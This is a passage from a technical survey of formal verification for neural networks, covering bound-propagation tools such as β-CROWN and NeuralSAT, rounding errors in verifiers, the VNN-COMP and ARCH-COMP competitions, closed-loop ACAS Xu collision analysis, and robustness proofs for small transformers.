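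This made exact verification possible for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample within a distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the test images, and proved that the other images have none. Nobody had determined this figure exactly for an MNIST classifier before.

The region around each image was small enough to keep most ReLUs stable. In a test on a classifier trained for robustness, the solver examined fewer than two cases per query on average, and none for the median query. Tjeng and colleagues then computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only those near the test image. The average number of cases rose to 650, and the search itself took 56 seconds instead of 0.08.

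### CROWN and the slope α

Linear programs are slow to solve for large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips usually used to train neural networks. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) therefore builds a complete verifier on CROWN, an existing bound-propagation method.

Like DeepPoly, CROWN works backward from the output with linear bounds, and it uses the same upper bound for an unstable ReLU. For the lower bound, CROWN can use any line αx with α between 0 and 1, because such a line never rises above the ReLU, while DeepPoly always uses α = 0 or α = 1.

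The choice matters in the following network, with x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − x/2.

The true output is |x|/2, so it's never negative. Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ −0.1. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives

y ≥ (α − 1/2)·x.

With α = 0, the right-hand side is −x/2, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. With α = 1, it is x/2, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1. Neither bound proves the property. With α = 1/2, the two terms cancel and y ≥ 0.

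The verifier can find this slope by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves α in the direction that improves the bound. At α = 0, the lowest point is at x = 1, where the bound equals α − 1/2, so raising α raises the bound by the same amount. At α = 0.4, the bound reaches −0.1 and the verifier can stop.

In a larger network, the verifier adjusts many slopes at once. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the verifier stops before finding the best slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the limits on the earlier layers held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program that uses the full triangles. Their method can also tune the slopes used to compute those earlier limits, which makes the triangles smaller and can make the bounds tighter than those of the linear program.

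### How β carries a split

Splitting at x = 0 would also prove the property. For x between 0 and 1, the ReLU is active and y = x/2, which is at least 0. For x between −1 and 0, it is inactive and y = −x/2, which is also at least 0.

This works because the ReLU's input is the network's own input, so the split halves the input range. Most ReLUs lie deeper in the network and receive a combination of many neurons' outputs. The condition "this ReLU is active" then cuts off an irregular part of the input region, and CROWN can't take that condition into account because it minimizes over the original region. If it ignored the condition in the example, it would use y = x/2 for the active case but still minimize over −1 to 1, and get −0.5 again.

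Wang and colleagues add the missing condition to the bound with a multiplier β, which must be at least 0. For an active ReLU with input z, they subtract βz from the output. Since z ≥ 0 throughout this case, subtracting βz can only lower the expression, so a lower bound on the new expression also holds for the original. In the example, the active case becomes

y ≥ x/2 − βx = (1/2 − β)·x.

With β = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 on the whole range from −1 to 1, so the verifier can conclude y ≥ 0 without shrinking the range. For the inactive case, where x ≤ 0, the verifier adds βx instead and gets (β − 1/2)·x, which is also 0 when β = 1/2. Gradient ascent adjusts α and β together.

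The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect impossible cases. Suppose one ReLU receives x − 0.5 and another receives −x − 0.5, and a case assumes both are active. The first condition requires x ≥ 0.5 and the second x ≤ −0.5, so no input satisfies both. Subtracting β times each ReLU's input adds β to the bound, because the x terms cancel. Increasing β therefore raises the bound without limit, and the verifier can discard the case. CROWN without β can't detect such cases, so a verifier that combines it with branch and bound still needs linear programs to be complete.

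### Many cheap cases

A GPU can compute bounds for several cases in one batch. Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 robustness queries for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per query. BaBSR, an earlier verifier, solves a linear program for each case. Fast-and-Complete computes bounds on a GPU, but without β.

| Method | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
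|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, splits chosen as in BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, splits chosen by FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The last version handled about 1,760 branches per second, while BaBSR needed more than two seconds for one. The times for the other tools come from their own developers, so differences in hardware account for part of the gap. FSB (filtered smart branching) shortlists promising ReLUs, computes the bounds that splitting each of them would give, and picks the best. FSB more than halved the number of branches. On a deeper network in the same experiment, β-CROWN with FSB needed 41 branches and under 6 seconds on average.

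Case splits also go past the convex relaxation barrier, the limit on what triangles alone can prove. For an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, a single pass of CROWN or DeepPoly proved robustness for 16% of 1,000 images. kPoly, which relaxes several neurons together, proved 44%, and β-CROWN proved 70%. An attack found enough counterexamples to show that no verifier could prove more than 84%, so 14% remained undecided. On a large convolutional network for CIFAR-10, β-CROWN proved 51.6%, compared with 42.1% for a single pass and an upper limit of 55%.

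α,β-CROWN is the complete tool built around these methods. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it also uses cutting planes. A cutting plane is an additional inequality that holds for every real run of the network but excludes some of the impossible values a relaxation allows. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 in the previous section's discussion of kPoly is an example. A conflict between splits can take this form too. If two ReLUs can't both be active, their variables in the mixed-integer encoding satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

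For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can use the mixed-integer encoding, with limits computed from the optimized slopes. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample and tightens the limits on the earlier layers. They report that it more than halved both the size of the problem and the running time for networks that serve as stability proofs for control systems.

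### NeuralSAT: clause learning around the same bounds

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, returned to the SMT design with NeuralSAT. Its SAT engine chooses which ReLUs are active, and a theory solver checks the choices with linear programs and CROWN-type bounds. In Ehlers's own description of Planet, Minisat learns clauses as usual, although Duong and colleagues write that Planet and Reluplex had sacrificed clause learning. But Planet didn't have the bounds and GPU software that NeuralSAT could use.

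Their example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2:

- h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1

The property is y ≤ 0, so NeuralSAT searches for an input with y > 0. The initial bounds give y ≤ 1, which doesn't rule out such an input. NeuralSAT first assumes that h₂ is inactive. Then y is at most −1, which contradicts y > 0, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "h₂ is active".

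If h₂ is active, x₁ + x₂ must be greater than 1. The theory solver finds that the input to h₁ is then at least 0.5, so h₁ must be active too and needs no split. With both ReLUs active, y equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This again contradicts y > 0, so the property holds.

The learned clause saves no work here, since branch and bound would also move on to the active case. Clauses help when a contradiction depends on only some of the choices. Suppose the engine sets ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 to active, and the choices for 2 and 3 alone cause the contradiction. The clause "2 or 3 is inactive" also rules out setting both to active when ReLU 1 is inactive, a case where branch and bound without learning would have to compute bounds again.

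NeuralSAT also restarts the search if it has explored 300 branches or run for 50 seconds without finishing. It then splits the ReLUs in a different order but keeps the learned clauses, so an unlucky early choice wastes less time.

### How much clause learning adds

To measure the benefit of restarts, Duong and colleagues generated 60 difficult robustness queries for 42 variants of a CIFAR-10 network. They left out queries that α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 20 more of the 60 queries with restarts than without, an increase of 53%. The median number of choices fell by 9%.

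Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of clause learning by itself. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would be of little use without the clauses, because the verifier would just repeat the search in another order. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a different order can sometimes lead to a much shorter proof.

They also point out that in their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons and could therefore exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. However, branch and bound excludes just as many whenever it closes a case after 16 splits. A clause adds to this only by excluding combinations outside the current branch, which they don't count.

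A comparison with other tools gives more indirect evidence. The table shows how many queries each tool solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Networks | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2021 version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 185 | 184 | 184 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 90 | 78 | 57 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, mostly convolutional | 203 | 190 | 187 | – |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 144 | 72 | 61 | – |
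| The 60 difficult queries | 60 | 60 | 58 | – |

Marabou could not run on the larger networks. Duong and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's advantage there to clause learning, but NeuralSAT also had the faster GPU bounds. α,β-CROWN used the same type of bounds without clause learning and solved more queries than NeuralSAT in every row. Its developers had worked on it for over four years and tuned it for each set of networks, while NeuralSAT was an untuned prototype. The results show that a solver with clause learning can compete with the best branch-and-bound tools, but also that a tool can solve the most queries without it. No tool solved the other 72 queries on the residual networks.

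A year later, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended NeuralSAT into a tool called VeriStable. After each choice, VeriStable uses linear programs to look for ReLUs that have become stable. In the paper's example, the first bounds put one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron is active and needs no split. VeriStable also follows several branches in parallel. Duong and colleagues report that all the changes together let it solve 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT.

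### What the new tools kept from SMT solvers

The basic case split survived unchanged, and so did the early check of incomplete choices. Deriving consequences from these choices now means computing bounds and finding ReLUs that have become stable. The other parts of the search differ more:

| Task | Planet | β-CROWN (2021) | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organize the search | SAT solver | list of cases, processed in batches | SAT solver with restarts |
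| Check a case | linear program | linear bounds, tuned by gradient ascent | linear program and linear bounds |
| Respond to a contradiction | learn a clause | discard the case | learn a clause |

Finding counterexamples has largely become a separate task. Planet reports one only after it has settled every ReLU. NeuralSAT first attacks the network with random sampling, then with gradients, and begins its search only if both attacks fail. α,β-CROWN also tries to disprove a property quickly before the main search.

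Unlike Reluplex, neither tool repairs ReLUs one pair at a time. General-purpose solvers still have a role, though a smaller one. NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for its linear programs, and α,β-CROWN requires it only for certain sets of queries.

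## ACAS Xu after the proofs: rounding errors and the aircraft in flight

Reluplex proved its ACAS Xu properties assuming exact real arithmetic, and each property concerns a single advisory. But an aircraft's computer rounds numbers, and whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. Researchers have since found failures caused by rounding and failures that arise over successive advisories.

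### Numbers with a limited number of digits

A computer usually stores a number in 32 or 64 bits and has to round most results to fit. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can break a property that holds for real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

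The error occurs in the divisor, which should be 16.00000286 for the larger input. Just above 16, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer rounds the divisor up to 16.00000381, which makes the result of the division too small.

A ReLU never needs rounding, but the weighted sums before it do, and their results depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to the large number twice therefore changes nothing, while adding 1 + 1 first and then the large number gives 16,777,218. Different processors and software libraries may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

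Reluplex, the verifier, also rounds its calculations. It uses floating-point numbers (the standard rounded format) because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower, and a query on a large network can require millions of simplex steps, called pivots. After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex inserted its current values into the original equations to measure the accumulated error. If the error exceeded one millionth, it rebuilt its current equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Reluplex's developers acknowledged that these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

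*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's results in practice. For an already trained network, Jia and Rinard efficiently found inputs that refute a complete verifier's robustness claim. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) shows that an attacker can also design a network that a complete verifier wrongly certifies as robust.

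For an ordinary network, rounding errors matter more when the margin between scores is small. Suppose a verifier proves that "stop sign" keeps the highest score for every image within a distance δ. If its smallest lead over the other scores is 0.1, rounding is unlikely to reverse it. But if someone has searched for the largest δ that still allows a proof, the smallest lead may be close to 0, and an error in the seventh digit can reverse it. A large margin offers less protection when someone designs the network to deceive the verifier, because they can choose weights that magnify the rounding errors.

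Jia and Rinard conclude that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own calculations. A bound-propagation tool can account for its own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This makes the intervals slightly wider, but they still contain the true values. PyRAT's developers say that their tool remains sound in floating-point arithmetic.

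### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the result can depend on the machine. In 2025, the organizers of VNN-COMP found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* attributes the difference to rounding and reports that the organizers had not noticed the problem in earlier years.

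They therefore evaluated the tools twice. In the strict version, a counterexample had to break the property on the competition's own machine. In the tolerant version, it could miss by up to one millionth. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, informed the participants that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place. It had a larger effect on the number of answers that counted as incorrect, a category that also includes missing counterexamples:

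| Tool | Strict check | Tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of them can contradict another tool's claim that the property holds. A tool can correctly prove a property that holds by less than a millionth and still lose points under the tolerant rule. SobolBox, however, only samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. When it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, although its developer describes this answer as unsound.

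The organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of test problems in the competition avoid this difficulty.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains only false properties. The team hid the counterexamples so that the usual gradient attacks have trouble finding them. A verifier that claims to prove one of these properties probably has a bug. Making no mistakes on the benchmark doesn't show that a verifier works, because one that always ran out of time would make none either.

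SAT ReLU, which Manino contributed, includes true and false properties. Each problem starts from a random yes/no formula with up to 100 variables, of the kind that SAT solvers handle. Half of the 100 formulas can be made true and half can't. Manino translated each formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A clause such as "p or q or not r" can become

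1 − ReLU(r − p − q).

This equals 0 if p and q are false and r is true, the only combination that violates the clause. For every other combination of 0 and 1, it equals 1. The network's first output reaches 1 if every clause equals 1.

The inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so setting them all to 0.5 would make every clause count as satisfied, even if the formula can't be made true, because three alternatives worth 0.5 each add up to 1.5. A second output prevents this by becoming positive whenever an input is neither 0 nor 1. For a single variable, the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) does this, since it is 0 at both ends and positive in between. The query asks for an input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula can be made true, so the designer knows the right answer before any verifier runs.

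### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can reveal bugs in a verifier but can't show that none remain. Verifiers are also usually too complex to verify. Marabou can instead produce a proof, which a much simpler program checks.

For each case without a counterexample, such a proof combines the network's equations into one that can't hold within the variables' limits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) explains that Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees such a combination whenever the equations have no solution within those limits.

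Their example network ends with y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are outputs of ReLUs. The query is whether y can be −1 or lower. The equation can be rewritten as

y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0.

Since f₂ and f₃ are never negative, the left side is at most −1 and can't equal 0. The checker needs only this equation and the bounds on its three variables to confirm that there is no counterexample.

During the search, the verifier usually derives many more facts than it needs. In the same network, the ReLU with output f₂ receives −2f₁ as its input, where f₁ is the output of an earlier ReLU. Since f₁ can't be negative, f₂ is always 0. The verifier records this as a lemma with its own proof, in case it is useful later, but the contradiction above doesn't depend on it. In large searches, lemmas like this accumulate, so the proofs use a lot of memory and take a long time to check.

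Isac and colleagues start from each contradiction and trace which limits it uses, which lemmas produced those limits, and which earlier lemmas these depend on. Marabou can then delete all other lemmas. A further step looks for unnecessary dependencies, which often allows more lemmas to be deleted. The best version reduced average proof size by 37 to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and proof-checking time by 30 to 88%. It increased verification time by 7 to 20%.

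With a checker that uses exact arithmetic, we don't have to trust the verifier's code or its rounding. But the equations in the proof still describe an ideal network that doesn't round, so the proof doesn't cover rounding errors in the network that runs on the aircraft. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organizers call this a longer-term goal.

### Verifying the code

To account for the network's own rounding, a verifier has to know the number format and the order of the operations. VNN-COMP's exchange format for networks doesn't specify all of this, but a C program does. Manino and colleagues therefore tested whether existing verifiers for C programs can handle neural networks.

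They assembled 912 examples with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For simple functions, they found the answers by trying every input, which is feasible because a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. They then ran eight leading software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition.

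On average, a tool gave the correct answer for 11% of the examples, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about one in five of the answers was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one network layer at a time. They also lacked full support for the standard library of mathematical functions, whose exact results can differ from one implementation to another. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for the missing functions, the results hardly improved.

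Lack of practice may explain part of this. Most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the examples came out. The larger collection has been part of the yearly competition for software verifiers since the 2026 edition. But the difference in scale is large for now. Specialized network verifiers can prove some robustness properties of networks with more than a million neurons if they ignore how the final code rounds.

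### From one advisory to a collision

Aircraft could still collide even if the network calculated every advisory perfectly. Property 3, for example, requires ACAS Xu to advise a turn when the intruder is close ahead and approaching. It doesn't specify the direction, so the network may advise a left turn and then, a second later, a right turn. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a verifier has to analyze the whole loop in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the new positions become the next input. Reluplex's developers listed this as future work in 2017.

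Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions. They made five assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight ahead at a constant speed.
- The aircraft with ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed, and the system can change its advisory once per second.
- Turns follow the advised rate exactly, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict" means flying straight.
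- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

A real system has to handle delayed reactions, noisy sensors and intruders that turn, but it should at least be safe under these ideal conditions.

An encounter begins with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The aircraft using the system may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200. Bak and Tran considered encounters at the same altitude and encounters in which the vertical separation runs out during the flight. They checked the distance once per second, so their method would miss a near collision that occurred only between two checks, though they describe how to extend it.

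### Working backward through a grid

Bak and Tran avoided analyzing the ReLUs by rounding positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, for example in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All situations in the same grid cell then produce the same network input and get the same advisory, so the verifier only has to run the network once per cell. This works for a network of any size, as long as the number of cells remains manageable.

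The search starts from collision states. With the coarse grid, Bak and Tran divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 parts. Each part covers a small range of positions, speeds and headings, with one previous advisory.

Suppose the last advisory in one of these parts was "strong left". The verifier calculates where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier for a strong left turn to bring them there. The turning aircraft's heading, for example, was 3 degrees further to the right. The verifier then runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier positions. It keeps the cells where the networks advise "strong left", because the system could have taken this path, and discards the rest. It then repeats the process for the second before that.

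If no earlier states remain, the system can't reach these collision states. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the verifier has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. The method resembles the search for reachable states in model checking, but runs backward from the collision states. This saves work because collision states are a small part of all possible states.

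The result applies at first only to the system that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each collision with the original networks, without rounding. They made the grid finer and searched again if the aircraft missed each other in the replay. They proved that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded system is safe.

In abstraction refinement, a proof for the simplified system also holds for the real one. But the rounded ACAS Xu is a different system that behaves similarly, so a proof that it is safe would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft used the same rounding.

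### Collisions in ideal conditions

With the coarse grid, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision, and the aircraft also collided in the replay with the original networks. In one encounter, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft flies too slowly to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining, or an additional advisory that forbids turning.

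In another, more worrying encounter, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The networks then command a turn that brings the aircraft back into the intruder's way. Simulations of the system's benefit usually compare the number of near collisions with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

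A third encounter points to a possible cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. The situation has hardly changed at that moment, but the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumps from one end of its range to the other, from −180 to +180 degrees.

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for faster aircraft. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It holds only for the rounded system. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision using the original networks, at 964.1 feet per second.

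They also tested random simulation under the same assumptions. For encounters at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations found 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation ran out during the flight, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million simulations. The fastest aircraft in any of these collisions flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 feet per second that the backward search found. Random simulation therefore finds typical failures but can miss whole ranges of speeds in which others occur.

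These rates come from sampling all permitted speeds and directions evenly, so they aren't estimates for real air traffic. The collisions also don't show that the networks are worse than the lookup table they replaced. Bak and Tran didn't analyze the table, and in simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table and the networks had almost the same risk. Bak and Tran analyzed the networks of an early prototype, so their results aren't evidence for or against the same faults in the ACAS Xu system intended for actual aircraft.

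### What closed-loop tools can handle

The backward search relied on simple flight rules and a system with few inputs. Most closed-loop tools work forward. They start with a set of possible states, compute bounds on the controller network's output, use them to enclose all the states the machine can reach by the next control step, and repeat. Every round adds some states that the machine can't reach. If each step made the set an extra 1% too wide, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 steps and 145 times after 500.

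ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for tools that analyze machines and their controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for neural network controllers. Four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach (an extension of α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach. The following table shows the best result for each of the 12 benchmarks.

| System | State variables | Time covered | Result |
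|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proved |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proved for three controllers |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | proved |
| VerticalCAS collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | some cases proved, others violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | one controller proved, one violated |
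| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violated |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 3 s | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unsolved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | proved for two controllers |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |

The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, which makes them far smaller than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation. Difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of state variables, since the tools solved the quadrotor, which has twelve, but not the spacecraft docking task, which has four. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking task to its nonlinear safety condition, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The set of reachable states that CORA computed grew uncontrollably, although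 the simulations looked stable.

The controller balancing a pole on a cart makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in the ten seconds covered. CORA succeeded only after reducing each of the four ranges of starting values to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach had to reduce six ranges to 1% of their width, while CORA proved the full set in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes.

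Training a controller on sets of states instead of single points can make a proof much easier. For the robot, it cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. The result can also depend on how the control loop is modelled. The single pendulum's controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which models the controller as acting continuously, found a violation.

VerticalCAS is the closest of the 12 to ACAS Xu. It advises pilots to climb or descend and uses nine networks, each with five layers of 20 ReLUs. At the start, the pilot's aircraft is descending at one of four speeds, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below it, and 25 seconds remain until the two meet horizontally. The pilot can respond to an advisory with different accelerations, but the tools fixed the acceleration in advance.

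If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, the requirement holds for the two slower descents and fails for the two faster ones. If the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration, it holds only for the slowest descent. The requirement is that the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the next ten seconds, when they are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a failure doesn't mean a collision.

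The results are essentially the same as in 2025, when the competition used the same 12 benchmarks, though JuliaReach became faster on several of them. Other researchers have also used forward methods to verify the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop, but according to Bak and Tran, they did so only for particular scenarios with small starting sets.

A certificate is a second network that marks some states as safe. A verifier checks that every marked state meets the safety requirement, and that one control step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. If both hold, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe however long it runs. The verifier doesn't have to follow the machine step by step, so errors don't accumulate.

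VNN-COMP 2025 included certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. Their designers built the machine's behavior and its controller into the network, so an ordinary verifier can check both of a certificate's conditions. Unlike a local robustness query, this check covers the machine's entire permitted range of states.

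## Transformers and language models: what has been proved

In the networks discussed so far, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights that stay fixed after training. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply together values that both depend on the input, which makes them much harder to verify. Researchers have proved robustness for small transformers that classify sentences, and have proved properties of individual parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For larger models, they have bounded a model's output for a single prompt and produced statistical estimates.

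### What attention adds

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a vector called its embedding. In an attention head, every token has three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies its query with the key of each token j, which gives a score sⱼ. The softmax function turns these scores into weights,

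aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. When the words can vary, so do both factors in each product of query and key, and again in each product of weight and value.

A single case split makes a ReLU exact, because the function consists of two linear pieces. The product xy has no linear pieces. In the first verifier for transformers, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, therefore enclosed each product between two linear functions. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then x − l and y − m are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out gives

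xy ≥ m·x + l·y − l·m,

and an upper bound follows in the same way. For x and y between −1 and 1, the product lies between −x − y − 1 and x − y + 1. At x = y = 0, these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1, although the product is 0.

Splitting the range of x at 0 reduces the error but does not remove it. For x between 0 and 1, the bounds become −x and x, so at x = 0.5 and y = 0 they still allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Halving one of the ranges again halves the error at the center, but no number of splits makes the product linear. A search can still succeed if the property holds with some margin.

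Softmax causes a different loss of precision. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. A verifier that computes separate intervals for the numerator and the denominator gets a range from 0.07 to 3.69, because it doesn't account for the numerator also being part of the denominator. Even with the correct range for each weight, it may not enforce that the weights add up to 1, and so allow both to be 0.88 at once. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derived tighter bounds for softmax as a whole and proved robustness in more cases on small image and sentiment classifiers. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that softmax is a smaller problem than the product of a varying query with the keys.

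### The first transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one to three layers to decide whether a review is positive or negative. Each layer had four attention heads and roughly half a million weights. Transformers normally divide each vector by a measure of its spread, but they removed this step to get tighter bounds. They then looked for the largest distance within which they could prove that moving one word's embedding never changes the answer.

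The table shows averages over ten test sentences from each of two review collections, Yelp and SST. For comparison, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changes the answer.

| Reviews and layers | Nearest word that changes the answer | Proved with intervals | Proved with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 1.103 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 |
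| Yelp, 3 layers | 1.090 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.658 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.590 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 |

Linear bounds are far tighter than intervals, but they also get looser with depth. On Yelp, as layers are added, the proved distance falls from about 50% to 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Shi and colleagues left out pre-trained models such as BERT because nobody could yet compute tight bounds for them.

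The comparison column also shows that checking replacements of a single word doesn't require a verifier, since a program can try them all. Verifiers become useful when many words can change at once. If each of 15 words has three synonyms, there are about a billion versions of the sentence. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to prove robustness for long sentences in which any word can be replaced by any of its synonyms. Trying all the combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

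Bonaert and colleagues' tool, DeepT, extends zonotopes to regions that limit the total change as well as the change in each component. They report average provable distances 28 times larger than before. The code repository, *DeepT*, includes a six-layer example. But Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT doesn't prove more than the earlier method when that method traces its bounds all the way back to the input, and that DeepT's main advantage is speed.

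Huang and colleagues made the linear bounds adjustable, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. For x and y between −1 and 1, both −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1 are lower bounds on xy, and so is every mixture α(x + y) − 1 with α between −1 and 1. For the expression xy − x/2 − y/2, α = −1 gives a lower bound of −4, and α = 1 gives −2. With α = 1/2, the linear terms cancel and the bound is −1, the true minimum.

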